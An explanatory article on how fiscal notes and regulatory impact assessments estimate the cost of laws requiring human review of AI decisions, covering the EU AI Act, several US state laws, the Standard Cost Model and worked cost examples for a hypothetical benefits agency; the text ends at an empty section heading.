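# How governments estimate the costs of requiring human review of AI decisions

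## What human review laws require and who estimates their cost

Human review laws require a person to examine certain decisions that an AI system makes or proposes about individuals, and give that person the power to change them. These laws now cover lending, insurance, health care, hiring, public benefits and app-based work. Human review costs money, mostly in wages, so officials usually publish a cost estimate before a government adopts such a law. In US state legislatures, the estimate is a fiscal note. The European Union and many other governments prepare a regulatory impact assessment.

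When an AI system marks a claim for social security benefits for refusal, a law can involve a person in the decision in four ways. It can require approval first, so that the refusal has no effect until an official has read the file and agreed. It can let the refusal take effect at once but give the claimant a right to have it reviewed on request. It can require live monitoring, in which a supervisor watches the system process thousands of claims and shuts it down if, for example, refusals in one district suddenly double. Or it can set limits at the design stage, such as barring the system from refusing any claim with a missing document and making it pass those claims to staff.

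Renda, Arroyo and colleagues (2021) estimated the cost of the EU's planned AI rules in *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, written for the European Commission. They used the same four types, which they took from a 2020 Commission white paper. Their example of approval beforehand was a refused benefit, and their example of review on request was a refused credit card. Their example of monitoring was the stop button in a driverless car, and their example of design limits was a car that stops when visibility is poor.

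Strictly speaking, only approval beforehand and review on request are human review, because only they involve a person looking at one claimant's file and deciding whether the result stands. Monitoring and design limits belong to human oversight, the wider duty to watch, interrupt and correct a system. Much of this oversight can happen without anyone opening an individual file.

Cost depends heavily on which of the four a law requires. If an agency refuses 10,000 claims a year and 5% of the refused claimants ask for a review, approval beforehand means 10,000 reviews and review on request means 500. The cost of monitoring depends on how many hours the system runs and how many people watch it. Design limits take engineering work, mostly before launch, plus staff time for the cases the system hands over. Because of these differences, Renda and colleagues found it hard to put a single price on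 human oversight.

### Examples in current law

Article 14 of the EU AI Act mainly requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, the categories on which the Act places its main obligations. It divides the work between the provider, which develops the system and puts it on the market under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it. Under the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the provider must design the system so that people can effectively oversee it while it runs. The provider can build in the necessary measures, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. The people overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits, override or reverse an output, and stop the system safely. They must also stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's answer because a machine gave it.

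Article 14 requires people to check every decision in only one case. When a system identifies people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces, two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, though uses in policing, migration, border control and asylum may be exempt. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation in force since 27 July 2026 according to the law firm Cooley, extended the deadlines for high-risk systems. They are now 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses in the Act's Annex III and 2 August 2028 for systems under Annex I, which covers regulated products, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*. Any estimate of what Article 14 costs is therefore still *ex ante*, a forecast made before the rule takes effect, rather than *ex post*, a measure of what organisations spent.

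Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189*, which became law in 2026, provides for human review after a decision has been made. It regulates automated decision-making technology (ADMT), meaning technology that processes personal data to make, guide or assist a decision about an individual. When ADMT materially influences a refusal or other adverse outcome in one of the act's fields, which include public benefits, the person may ask the deployer for "meaningful human review and reconsideration". Under the act's definition, the reviewer must be trained, have the authority to overturn the decision, consider the relevant primary evidence available, and not default to the system's output.

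But the deployer owes this review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", so it can argue that it doesn't have to provide an expensive one. By 1 January 2027, the state's attorney general must adopt rules to clarify the section.

Iowa has banned decisions by AI alone, but only in health insurance. Insurers often require prior authorization, which means they must agree to pay before a treatment goes ahead, and specialist firms judge the requests. The Iowa General Assembly's *House File 2635* (2026) lets those firms use AI for a first look at a request, but not as the sole basis for denying, delaying or downgrading it on grounds of medical necessity. For requests from 1 January 2027, a physician in the same or a similar specialty as the requesting doctor must make any denial or downgrade and sign written reasons for it. If the requester is not a physician, a clinical peer does this. If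 the requester asks for a consultation about a denial, it must take place within seven business days, and any appeal must go to a reviewer who had no part in the original decision.

A single denial in Iowa can therefore require specialist time three times, while an approval may require no human time, so the insurer's review costs depend on how often it issues denials. According to PYMNTS's *States Expand Guardrails on AI Use in Health Insurance Decisions*, Georgia will have a similar rule from the same date. AI may not issue an adverse determination there until a qualified person has completed a review involving a clinical peer.

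Some laws combine several forms. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024) covers platform work, such as delivery and driving through an app. A human being must take any decision to restrict, suspend or close a worker's account. Workers can ask the platform to review other automated decisions, and the platform has two weeks to send a reasoned written reply. At least every two years, it must also evaluate how such decisions affect its workers. Platforms must have "sufficient human resources" for oversight and may not dismiss or discipline staff for doing this work. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. To estimate its cost, an analyst would need separate counts of suspensions, review requests and evaluations, and a judgement about how many staff are sufficient.

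### Fiscal notes and impact assessments

A fiscal note is a legislature's official estimate of how a bill would affect public revenue and spending. In Colorado, the legislature's nonpartisan staff write one for every bill introduced. Before a bill's introduction, analysts share a confidential draft with the state agencies it would affect and begin collecting data from them, according to Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *Fiscal Note FAQs* (2026). The staff then make their own analysis and note where a department differs, according to the Colorado Department of Revenue. They may revise the note when legislators amend the bill.

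Colorado's executive branch supplied the estimates until 1989. Colorado Legislative Council Staff say the change was meant to provide an independent assessment from someone other than the affected agencies. An agency that dislikes a bill has a motive to overestimate its cost. In Minnesota, agencies still prepare the figures and a nonpartisan legislative office reviews them for accuracy and objectivity, according to the commercial site GovBuddy. Legislators can ignore the estimates, which Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *Overview of the Fiscal Note Process* (2026) describes as a non-binding tool.

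Fiscal notes cover only state and local budgets, so the note on Colorado's own ADMT bill leaves out the banks, insurers and employers that will have to carry out reviews. Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *SB 26-189 Fiscal Note* (2026) puts the increase in state spending at $56,286, in one year only. The money pays for 0.4 of a full-time equivalent (FTE), the work of one full-time employee for a year, for a government lawyer who will help write the rules. Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *SB 20-133* (2020) analyses a separate bill that provided for up to eight "business notes" on how bills affect firms, which suggests that ordinary fiscal notes did not already cover those effects.

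A regulatory impact assessment is broader, estimating a rule's costs and benefits to the whole economy, including firms. The body that proposes the rule normally writes the assessment, often with paid outside help. The European Commission proposed the AI Act, and its contractors, Renda's team, came from the think tank CEPS and the consultancies ICF and Wavestone. They finished in April 2021, the same month the Commission published its proposal. The Commission's Regulatory Scrutiny Board, which includes officials and outside experts, examines draft assessments before a proposal is published. In California, the Department of Finance comments on agencies' assessments of major regulations. Renda's team also tested some of its figures on specialists at a workshop. Most of the specialists thought the hourly wage was too low for AI experts, but the team kept it in the final study.

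The two documents differ most in how they treat benefits. If a reviewer restores a payment that the system wrongly refused, an impact assessment should count the gain to the claimant. A fiscal note has no category for that gain, and because the restored payment is public spending, a note that included it would record the review's main benefit as a cost. Benefits are also hard to value in an impact assessment, because a wage is much easier to express in euros than the harm of a wrongful refusal. Renda and colleagues described the harms of AI in one part of their study and estimated the cost of compliance in another.

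Both documents count only spending beyond a baseline, which is what governments or firms would spend without the new rule. If the benefits office already has an official read every refusal, a law requiring this adds nothing to its estimated costs. For firms, the part of a compliance cost that they would pay anyway is called the business-as-usual share. Renda and colleagues assumed that every AI system would need some action on human oversight, then reduced the total to account for what firms were already doing. Overestimating existing practice can make a costly rule appear to cost little.

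### Who pays, and for what

Four parties may have to spend money or time on reviewing the refused benefit claim. The provider of the software may have to redesign the screen so that an official can see the grounds for a refusal and reverse it, which is mostly a one-off cost per system. The deployer, here the benefits office, trains its reviewers and their replacements when they leave, and pays for the minutes spent on each file. An enforcing agency writes rules once and handles complaints every year. The claimant spends hours finding documents and writing the request, perhaps while living without the benefit, and Colorado's fiscal note has no line for that time.

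A fiscal note includes reviewers' wages when a state agency runs the AI system, because those wages are public money, but leaves them out when a private insurer runs it. Two bills with identical review duties can therefore have very different fiscal notes. A provider that spends more on its product will also try to recover the money through the licence fee, so an estimate that adds the provider's expense to the deployer's higher fee counts the same cost twice.

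The unit of the estimate also matters. Most official figures for firms come from some version of the Standard Cost Model, which multiplies time by wage, frequency and the number of firms affected. Renda and colleagues priced human oversight at EUR 7,764 per system, regardless of how many decisions the system makes. A per-system price suits a stop button but is a poor fit for Iowa's specialists, because their cost rises with every denial.

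The same official documents also estimate the costs of audit and documentation duties, which can be much larger than those of review. An audit examines a system or a firm's procedures, and documentation records how the system works, but neither changes the outcome for the claimant. The Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Artificial Intelligence Use in Health Insurance* (2026) describes a review rule in Nebraska, which bars insurers from denying care solely on the basis of AI output, and an audit rule in Maryland, which requires, among other things, that AI tools be open to state inspection and audit.

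Audit and documentation costs depend on the number of firms, products and years, and hardly at all on the number of people refused. Renda and colleagues estimate that a firm of 100 employees would pay a one-off EUR 80,000 to 160,000 for a quality management system, the documented procedures that keep its products compliant. Documentation would add EUR 10,000 to 30,000 per product, and the yearly outside audit about EUR 9,000. Their table also lists EUR 62,400 a year for "oversight", but this is the salary of one employee who maintains the quality management system and doesn't cover any review of AI decisions.

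Colorado's 2026 act removed the extensive risk-management and impact-assessment duties of the state's earlier AI law, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), and relies instead on notices, explanations and the right to request review. Developers must still give deployers instructions for meaningful human review, because reviewers who have to understand the main factors behind an output will often have no other way to learn them.

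The Illinois General Assembly's *Meaningful Human Review of Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a bill, would require state agencies to maintain continuous human review of automated decisions on public benefits. It would also require an impact assessment at least every two years, signed by a responsible reviewer. This assessment is an agency's own report on one AI system, covering matters such as accuracy, bias and security. It is not a regulatory impact assessment, in which a government estimates what a rule will cost.

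## The arithmetic behind an estimate of human review

The Standard Cost Model originated in the Netherlands as a way to measure the cost of paperwork, and almost every EU member state has adopted some version of it, according to Renda and colleagues. The version for EU legislation is in the European Commission's *‘Better regulation’ toolbox 2025* (2025), a manual for the officials who write impact assessments. Its core formula is:

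annual cost of a duty = (hourly labour cost × hours per action) × (number of organisations × actions per year)

If a law made 1,000 insurers file a report four times a year, and each report took two hours of work at €40 an hour, the duty would cost €320,000 a year. The analyst adds up the costs of the new duties in a proposal and subtracts the costs of any duties it removes.

The Commission tells analysts to assume that every organisation complies in full. Analysts should base the time on a "normally efficient" organisation, not an unusually fast or slow one. They must also subtract the business-as-usual share, which is the part of the cost that organisations would bear even without the law. In the Commission's example, an EU law requires a company to report all its greenhouse gas emissions, but national law would have required it to report carbon dioxide anyway, so perhaps 60% of the cost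 isn't new.

Strictly, the model covers only administrative costs, which come from keeping or supplying information. In the Commission's example, keeping a register of emissions is an administrative cost, but installing filters to meet a pollution limit is an adjustment cost, because it changes the firm's main activity. By that test, keeping a log of reviews is administrative, while the review itself is closer to an adjustment cost, because it changes how the organisation makes decisions. The arithmetic is nearly the same for both, but the Commission's "one in, one out" policy treats them differently. The Commission must offset new administrative burdens on firms and citizens by cutting existing ones, but for adjustment costs it promises only to compensate firms as far as possible. The policy doesn't cover costs to public agencies.

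When estimating the compliance costs of proposed regulations, Germany's federal ministries must follow the *Leitfaden zur Ermittlung und Darstellung des Erfüllungsaufwands in Regelungsvorhaben der Bundesregierung* (2022), a guide from the federal statistical office (Statistisches Bundesamt). It covers adjustment and paperwork costs for citizens, firms and public agencies. The aim is a realistic picture at reasonable effort, not scientific accuracy, and the guide has tables of standard minutes and wages for analysts with no better data. A document of the German parliament (Deutscher Bundestag) puts German firms' paperwork costs, calculated by this method, at about €60 billion a year as of May 2025.

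### Adapting the formula to review

For human review, the number of decisions matters more than the number of organisations. The formula then becomes:

annual cost = (F + D × s × h × w) × (1 − b)

Here F is the fixed yearly cost, such as training and software, D is the number of decisions a year, s is the share of decisions that a person reviews, h is the hours per review, and w is the hourly cost of the reviewer's labour. The business-as-usual share, b, runs from 0 to 1. Using a single b is a simplification. If an office already has the software but none of the reviewers, the analyst should subtract separately for each.

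Most of a law's review requirements affect the estimate through s. If a person must approve every decision, s is 1. If a person must approve only adverse decisions, s is the share of decisions that are adverse. If people have a right to review on request, s is that share multiplied by the request rate, the proportion of refused people who ask. The assumption of full compliance means that every agency carries out the reviews it owes, so it doesn't determine how many people request one.

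### Where the inputs come from

The numbers of decisions and refusals usually come from an agency's own records. For work that starts with an application, Statistisches Bundesamt's guide tells analysts to use the number of applications they expect in a year, or an average if the number fluctuates. If the number depends on how strictly officials act, analysts can use an upper limit. In one of the guide's invented examples, authorities inspect at most 20% of Germany's 222,442 hospitality businesses, which gives 44,488 inspections.

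An analyst can estimate how many minutes a task takes by timing staff, surveying organisations, asking experts or looking up a standard value. The European Commission accepts all four methods and expects fieldwork only in exceptional cases. Renda and colleagues started with standard German times and then consulted experts.

Hourly labour costs come from wage tables, but governments differ on what to include. The Commission adds 25% to the gross salary for overheads such as premises, heating and IT, whereas the German guide leaves overheads out. An official paid €40 an hour therefore costs €50 in one estimate and €40 in the other. Converting hours into posts also depends on the number of working hours assumed per year. Statistisches Bundesamt counts 200 working days of eight hours, or 1,600 hours, while a 40-hour contract nominally covers 2,080 hours, including holidays and sick leave.

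The business-as-usual share is often the weakest input because few organisations record what they would have done without a law. Renda and colleagues assumed that existing practice could cover at most half of the cost, and used that maximum for the IT industry.

Some estimates give the number of staff posts needed but not the minutes each case takes. In *Standardized Regulatory Impact Assessment*, which estimated the cost of California's proposed privacy and automated-decision rules, Behnke, Chang and colleagues (2024) calculated that the state's privacy agency would need half of one analyst's time, at $63,000 a year, to handle the documents that firms must submit. More than 52,000 firms would have to submit them. If each did so once a year, the analyst would have about a minute per firm. These documents are not requests for human review, but dividing staff time by the number of cases is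 a quick way to test any review estimate that gives only posts.

### An illustrative agency

Suppose a benefits agency makes 200,000 automated decisions a year, of which 60,000 are adverse. Its reviewers cost $50 an hour, and for simplicity, assume it has no fixed costs and does not already review decisions. A review on request takes longer than a routine one because the claimant has raised an objection and may have sent new evidence.

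| What triggers a review | Reviews a year | Minutes each | Hours a year | Annual cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every decision | 200,000 | 15 | 50,000 | $2,500,000 |
| Every adverse decision | 60,000 | 15 | 15,000 | $750,000 |
| Request, if 5% ask | 3,000 | 45 | 2,250 | $112,500 |
| Request, if 20% ask | 12,000 | 45 | 9,000 | $450,000 |

What triggers a review affects the estimate most. Reviewing refusals only on request, instead of reviewing every one, cuts the cost by 85% if 5% of refused claimants ask, even though each review takes three times as long. Each additional percentage point in the request rate adds $22,500, so review on request reaches the $750,000 cost of reviewing every refusal only when a third of refused claimants ask.

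How much the length of a review affects the total cost depends on what triggers the review. One more minute per review costs $50,000 a year if the agency reviews every refusal, but $2,500 if it reviews only the 5% of refusals for which the applicant requests it. A rough guess at the minutes is therefore good enough when reviews are on request, but not when every refusal is reviewed.

Labour costs affect the estimate less. In the German guide, average hourly costs in the public sector run from €28.50 for the lowest grade to €66.10 for the highest, a factor of 2.3, and an analyst who knows roughly who will do the work can narrow that range considerably. Adding the Commission's 25% for overheads would raise the $750,000 to $937,500. The definition of a working year can change a staffing plan by a similar proportion. Fifteen thousand hours of review need 9.4 posts at 1,600 hours each, but an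 agency that divided by 2,080 would hire for only 7.2.

A flat cost per system would be the same in every row of the table. Renda and colleagues calculated a cost of EUR 7,764 for human oversight of one system, including a tenth of one employee's time. That figure changes only with the price of the software. Their reference system costs EUR 170,000, and a system worth twice as much counts as two systems. An agency that bought a more expensive system would therefore have a higher estimate for human oversight even if it refused no one.

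### How many people ask

Nobody has used a new right to review yet, so an analyst estimating its cost has no request rate and usually substitutes the appeal rate from something similar. US health insurance has some of the best data, because patients and their doctors can appeal when an insurer refuses prior authorization. *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), by the US health policy research organisation KFF, covers the privately run version of Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older Americans. Insurers fully or partly refused 4.1 million requests in 2024, and patients or doctors appealed 11.5% of these refusals.

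The average covers a wide range of appeal rates, from 1.6% at Kaiser Foundation Health Plan to 19.9% at CVS Health. In traditional Medicare, which the government runs, people appealed 6.4% of all refusals in 2022, including 1.5% of those for certain medical equipment and 19.6% of those for non-emergency ambulance transport.

The imaginary agency's annual cost would be $36,000 at a request rate of 1.6%, $258,750 at the average rate of 11.5%, and $447,750 at 19.9%. The rate can also change over time. In Medicare Advantage it was 7.5% in 2019, and a rise from 7.5% to 11.5% would increase the agency's costs by more than half with no change in the law. An impact assessment can report this range, but the European Commission requires a single figure for its "one in, one out" calculator.

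These rates may not apply outside health insurance, and they cover refusals by people as well as by software. Patients often have a doctor's office to write the appeal, while someone who loses a benefit may have to write it alone, so the medical rates are probably too high for many agencies. A law that requires a clear notice of the right to review would raise the rate. It would be sensible to calculate the cost at several rates, including one near 20%.

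KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) has more recent data, from 2025, but it can't be used to calculate a request rate. Federal rules require insurers to publish only the percentage of appeals that succeed, not the number of appeals.

When a law requires review of every refusal, the cost depends on the refusal rate, which varied widely in the 2025 data. The large insurers in the analysis refused 12% of standard requests in Medicare Advantage, 14% in the privately managed part of Medicaid (the public programme for people on low incomes) and 18% in the federal marketplace for individual insurance. Across insurers, the rate ranged from 2% to 25%. For an agency making 200,000 decisions, reviewing each refusal for 15 minutes would cost $50,000 at the lowest rate and $625,000 at the highest.

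### How long a review takes

Published handling times are much harder to find. KFF reports that insurers typically answered standard requests in about a day in 2025, but this measures how long patients waited, not how long anyone spent on the file. Software may have decided in seconds, or the request may have sat in a queue for 23 hours before someone read it for five minutes. Response times therefore can't replace handling times in the formula.

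Statistisches Bundesamt gives standard times for public agencies at three levels of difficulty. Checking the substance of a case takes 8 minutes if it is simple, 60 if it is medium and 792 if it is complex. Checking and correcting a result, for example by having a second official look at it, takes 4, 60 or 3,030 minutes (more than six working days). For the imaginary agency, checking the substance of every refusal would cost an estimated $400,000 a year if the checks were classed as simple and $3 million if they were classed as medium. Under the guide, analysts should compare the standard times with expert judgement and use a more realistic figure if they have good evidence for one.

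It also includes times from a project on parental benefit, a German payment to parents of young children. Local officials spent 54 minutes on a claim from a parent with no earnings before the birth, 80 minutes on one from a parent with earnings, and 133 minutes on claims from self-employed people and other complicated cases. These totals include advice, data entry and filing. Checking and correcting the result took 5 minutes in the simplest group and 10 in the others.

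A reviewer who started again would have to go through the documents, obtain missing ones, redo the calculations and check the result, which would take a total of 13, 35 and 70 minutes in the three groups. By this measure, 15 minutes is more than enough to check a finished calculation but far too short for a fresh decision on a complicated claim. If all 60,000 refusals resembled the middle group, reviewing them all from the start would cost $1.75 million. These figures don't show whether a shorter review would catch the same errors.

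A budget for reviews needs the average review time. The Commission says that either the median or the average may be good enough, but even an accurate median can be misleading. If nine reviews take 10 minutes each and the tenth takes three hours, the median is 10 minutes and the average is 27. At $50 an hour, the estimate for 60,000 reviews is $500,000 using the median and $1.35 million using the average.

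A review also takes longer if the reviewer overturns the decision, because someone has to correct the record, issue a new notice and perhaps arrange a payment. The German guide allows at least 30 minutes for answering queries and correcting errors after a person has received a decision. According to KFF, Medicare Advantage insurers reversed 80.7% of the refusals that people appealed in 2024, while in traditional Medicare the figure was 28.7% in 2022. If 3,000 people asked the imaginary agency for a review and each reversal took an extra 30 minutes, the higher reversal rate would add about $60,500 to the $112,500 estimate, and the lower one about $21,500. An estimate that assumes most decisions are correct will tend to underestimate the cost of correcting the wrong ones.

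### Counting review that staff already do

A common error is to include the cost of work that the agency would do without the law. If staff already spend 15 minutes reviewing each of 24,000 of the 60,000 refusals, a law requiring review of them all adds only 36,000 reviews, so the correct estimate is $450,000, not $750,000.

Analysts can also subtract too much. An agency may say that its staff already check every refusal, when they only look at a summary screen for four minutes. If the law requires 15 minutes, the analyst should subtract four of them, about 27% of the cost, and the other 11 minutes would still cost $550,000. The analyst therefore has to know how long the existing check takes and what the reviewer looks at.

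Automation makes the baseline harder to define. The European Commission defines business-as-usual costs as the costs of activities that would continue if the legal obligation disappeared, so estimating them partly means predicting what an agency would do without the law. Suppose staff read every refusal today, but the agency plans to stop this once a new AI system is running. A law requiring review would then cost the agency the money it had planned to save, possibly the full $750,000 a year, even though nobody's workload increases. An analyst who looked only at current practice would put the cost at zero.

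The Commission also notes that new requirements can become part of normal business over time. The estimated cost of a review duty can therefore fall years later even if reviewers do the same work.

### Leaving out training, quality checks and delay

The opposite error is to count only the minutes that reviewers spend on files. Both manuals list training among the activities that analysts should consider. In the parental benefit project, training took two minutes per claim. At that rate, training for 60,000 refusals would cost the imaginary agency $100,000 a year. Quality checks would add $37,500 if a second person repeated one in every 20 reviews, at 15 minutes each.

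The formula also assumes that a reviewer is always free to take the next case. If the agency hires enough staff for a 5% request rate but 20% of people ask for a review, it will receive 12,000 requests in a year and complete 3,000. The remaining 9,000 would take the same staff three more years, and new requests would keep arriving. The agency's spending would still match the original estimate, because the extra requests would wait in a backlog instead of going to additional staff.

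A legal deadline, such as the two weeks in the EU's platform work directive, prevents this but raises the cost. The organisation needs enough reviewers for its busiest weeks, and some of them will have little to do in quiet weeks. If the imaginary agency's reviewers spent 80% of their paid time on reviews, the $450,000 estimate would rise to $562,500.

Delay also harms the people who are waiting, but their losses rarely appear in the total. The Commission classes unnecessary waiting as a "hassle cost" and says most impact assessments omit this category because its definition is unclear. The effort of asking for a review is missing too. Member states that use the Standard Cost Model don't count the cost of exercising a right to complain, because complaining is voluntary. The German guide does count citizens' time when federal rules require something of them, and reports it separately in hours.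 If each of the 3,000 people who asked the imaginary agency for a review spent two hours on the request, they would spend 6,000 hours, compared with 2,250 for the reviewers.

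## How the EU priced human oversight of one AI system

Renda and colleagues estimated the cost of human oversight at €7,764 for one AI system, pricing it as one of five requirements in the Commission's 2020 white paper. For each requirement, they broke the work into small office tasks, such as checking data or filling in forms, and looked up the German standard times for those tasks. They warned that oversight was "not easily applied to standardised tables", because nobody yet knew its scope or what type the law would require. So they assumed that a firm would give part of a data scientist's time to the job, upgrade its software and train its staff.

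| Item | Amount | Unit price | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data scientist | 0.1 FTE | €64,000 a year | €6,400 |
| Additional software | – | – | €500 |
| Staff time for hiring | 10 hours | €32 an hour | €320 |
| Staff time for software upgrades | 9 hours | €32 an hour | €288 |
| Staff time for training | 8 hours | €32 an hour | €256 |
| Total | | | €7,764 |

The data scientist accounts for 82% of the total, so the estimate depends mostly on the assumption that the role takes up a tenth of a post. The study introduces that fraction with "e.g.", as an example of the staff a firm might hire, and doesn't derive it from a number of decisions or a measured workload.

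The €64,000 salary is also modest. It covers 2,000 hours at €32, the average hourly rate in the EU's information and communication sector, with nothing added for the "experienced" data scientist the estimate assumes. Specialists objected to the rate, but the team kept it, reasoning that these specialists worked in more advanced economies and that an EU average was a reasonable reference point.

The other 27 hours don't include any review. The study's summary of tasks puts them under learning what the rule requires, internal meetings, external meetings and training courses. The summary also has headings for checking data and correcting errors, the closest to what a reviewer does, but oversight has no entry under either. The study calls the training "extensive", but its eight hours would cover one working day for one person, or 48 minutes each if ten caseworkers use the system.

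Renda and colleagues treated the whole sum as an annual cost. A firm pays its data scientist every year but would normally pay for recruitment and software only once, so under the study's assumptions later years should cost slightly less.

### What the study's team did not know

The team said it didn't know how many AI systems in use had too little oversight, whether firms would have to redesign their systems, or what kind of oversight would count as meaningful for each use. Specialists distinguish between a human in the loop, who takes part in each decision; a human on the loop, who supervises and can step in; and a human in command, who decides whether, when and how to use the system.

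These arrangements differ widely in cost. At the imaginary benefits agency, keeping a human in the loop for every decision would take 25 posts of 2,000 hours each, while having a human in command might take a few meetings.

Redesign could also be expensive. The study drew on a checklist by the Commission's expert group on AI to list possible activities, including stop buttons, design changes to counter automation bias, and extra software to explain outputs to users. An allowance of €500 and nine hours might cover a licence for a monitoring tool, but it would hardly pay for changes to the product.

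Some respondents to the Commission's consultation argued that human oversight could do harm where a system has to react very fast, for example to avoid an accident, and that people could make accurate outputs worse. The €7,764 estimate does not include the cost of slower or worse decisions.

### What a tenth of a post buys

At €32 an hour, €6,400 pays for 200 hours a year, or about 48 minutes per working day. If the system makes 10,000 decisions a year and the data scientist looks at each one, that allows 72 seconds per decision. At a million decisions, it allows less than a second each, but the estimate is still €7,764. The German statistical office uses a working year of 1,600 hours, which makes a tenth of a post 160 hours, or 58 seconds for each of 10,000 decisions.

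The 200 hours also cover only a small part of the work in other forms of oversight:

| Task | Hours needed a year | Share covered by 200 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewing all 60,000 refusals at the imaginary agency, 15 minutes each | 15,000 | 1.3% |
| Reviewing 3,000 refusals on request, 45 minutes each | 2,250 | 8.9% |
| Watching one system during office hours | 2,000 | 10% |
| Watching one system around the clock | 8,760 | 2.3% |

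Dividing the time by the number of decisions is a harsh test of the estimate, because Article 14 mostly doesn't require anyone to look at every decision. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026), a paper on people's roles in running AI systems, contrasts this with Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, which concerns decisions "based solely on automated processing" and seems to require a person to take part in the decision itself. If an organisation already employs caseworkers to meet that requirement, their wages are part of the baseline, and the AI Act adds only the cost of making their checks more effective.

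Two hundred hours is a more plausible budget for spot checks. At 15 minutes each, one person could examine 800 decisions a year. If the system's error rate were about 10%, a random sample of that size would measure it to within roughly two percentage points, whether the system made 10,000 decisions or a million. A flat price therefore makes some sense for measuring how well a system works, but much less for correcting individual decisions. With a million decisions and a 10% error rate, 100,000 people would receive a wrong decision, and the spot checks would find about 80 of them.

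The estimate is also an average. If nine systems in ten needed no extra staff and the tenth needed one full-time employee, 0.1 FTE would be the correct average even though no system needed that amount. But calculating such an average requires knowing how much oversight each kind of system needs, which the team didn't know. In addition, the Act's main duties fall on high-risk systems, which probably need more oversight than average.

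Much of the oversight work also requires expertise that a data scientist lacks. A data scientist can notice that a system's outputs have drifted, but will rarely know whether a particular claimant was entitled to a benefit or whether a doctor should overrule a diagnosis. A caseworker or clinician has to make those judgements, and the estimate includes none of their time except whatever share they receive of the eight hours of training.

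### One system with several users

Renda and colleagues did not distinguish between providers and users. They reasoned that providers would pass their costs on to buyers, so counting products at the point of sale was enough. This works reasonably well for testing and documentation, because a firm can do most of that work once for a product it sells many times. Oversight is different because every organisation that uses the product needs its own overseers.

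In the study's example of a small market, one developer sells a system to three organisations for €50,000 each. The total of €150,000 is slightly less than the €170,000 for one reference system, so the method puts the cost of oversight at about €6,850. That is about €2,280 per buyer, including 59 hours of a data scientist's time. If each buyer needed its own software, training and a tenth of a post, the three would pay €23,292 in total.

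The method allows the fewest hours of oversight for the cheapest systems. It counts a €17,000 tool as a tenth of a reference system and so allows 20 hours of oversight a year, even if a large employer uses the tool to screen every job application.

### How the Commission used the figure

The European Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2021) for the proposed AI Act kept the €7,764 figure but moved the cost to users. It listed oversight in a separate table, as an operating cost that arises "if at all", depending on the use. It estimated that, where oversight is appropriate, users would spend €5,000 to €8,000 a year on it, or around a tenth of a full-time job. It gave no calculation for this range, which corresponds to a full-time salary of €50,000 to €80,000.

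The officials had a good reason to move the cost to users, since the people who oversee a system mostly work for the organisation that uses it. But the tenth of a post was originally assumed for a product of a certain price, and the officials applied it to each user without new evidence of what users do. For a product with 100 users, the Commission's range implies a total of €500,000 to €800,000 a year. The study's method would produce a similar total only if the product's sales were about €11 million to €17.5 million.

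The change also removed oversight from suppliers' compliance costs. Officials added up the costs of the data, documentation and information duties to get about €10,000 per system, and used this sum as the starting point for their EU-wide total. Yet the proposal required suppliers to design their systems so that people could oversee them. The assessment included no separate amount for that work apart from the €500 for software, which was now listed as a cost to users.

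In *What costs should we expect from the EU's AI Act?* (2021), Haataja and Bryson noted that the Commission had interpreted some of the study's figures differently and left out some categories of cost. They advised treating the study and the impact assessment as separate sources.

A firm with a heavy workload could pay more than the European Commission estimated, even though the Commission described its method as giving the "theoretical maximum of costs". The Commission called it a maximum because it assumed that firms must take new measures for every requirement. An organisation that needed two full-time reviewers would pay €128,000 a year at the study's wage, 16 times the top of the Commission's range.

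### The duty adopted in 2024

CEPS's *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) dates the study's figure to late 2020, before the Commission had published its proposal for the Act. CEPS defended the study against a critic who had used its numbers to reach a much larger total, but accepted that the final Act could cost more or less than the study had estimated.

The adopted Act divides human oversight duties between Article 14, mostly for providers, and Article 26, for deployers. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026), a paper that models penalties for ineffective oversight, argues that the law requires a person who can override the system, not merely one who is present. According to the paper, the Commission's draft guidelines apply the same principle, so a firm can't take a system out of the high-risk category by adding a reviewer who cannot in fact overturn its output.

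| Duty in the adopted Act | Who has it | What the 2021 estimate included |
|---|---|---|
| Design the system so that people can understand, override and stop it | Provider | €500 of software and 9 hours; redesign was an open question |
| Assign oversight to competent, trained staff with enough authority | Deployer | 0.1 FTE of a data scientist and 10 hours for hiring |
| Enable overseers to stay alert to automation bias | Provider, with training by the deployer | Part of 8 hours of training |
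| Have two people separately confirm a biometric match | Deployer | No separate amount |

Authority may be the hardest of these to price. An employee who spends 48 minutes a day on oversight can report a problem, but to overturn a refusal, they usually have to persuade or outrank the department that made it. That could require a more senior employee and time to settle disagreements.

Neither article sets a number of hours. Under Article 14, as quoted in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025), oversight should aim to "prevent or minimise the risks to health, safety or fundamental rights". The measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context of use, so two organisations with the same software could need very different amounts of staff time.

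*On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) turns the article into a checklist for hiring systems. Among other things, a firm must decide who is responsible for oversight, such as the developer or a recruiter, and whether that person steps in after each critical step or only at the end. With 10,000 applicants, the estimated 200 hours would allow 72 seconds per applicant for a single check at the end, or 24 seconds per check if someone checked every applicant at three stages.

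The two-person rule for remote biometric identification is easier to price, because the work rises with the number of matches. If two people each spent five minutes checking every match, 200 hours of work would cover 1,200 matches a year, including false ones, or about three a day. The deployer may also have to pay people to wait for matches. Keeping two people on duty for 2,000 hours each a year would cost €128,000 at €32 an hour, even if the system produced only ten matches.

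### Official estimates since 2021

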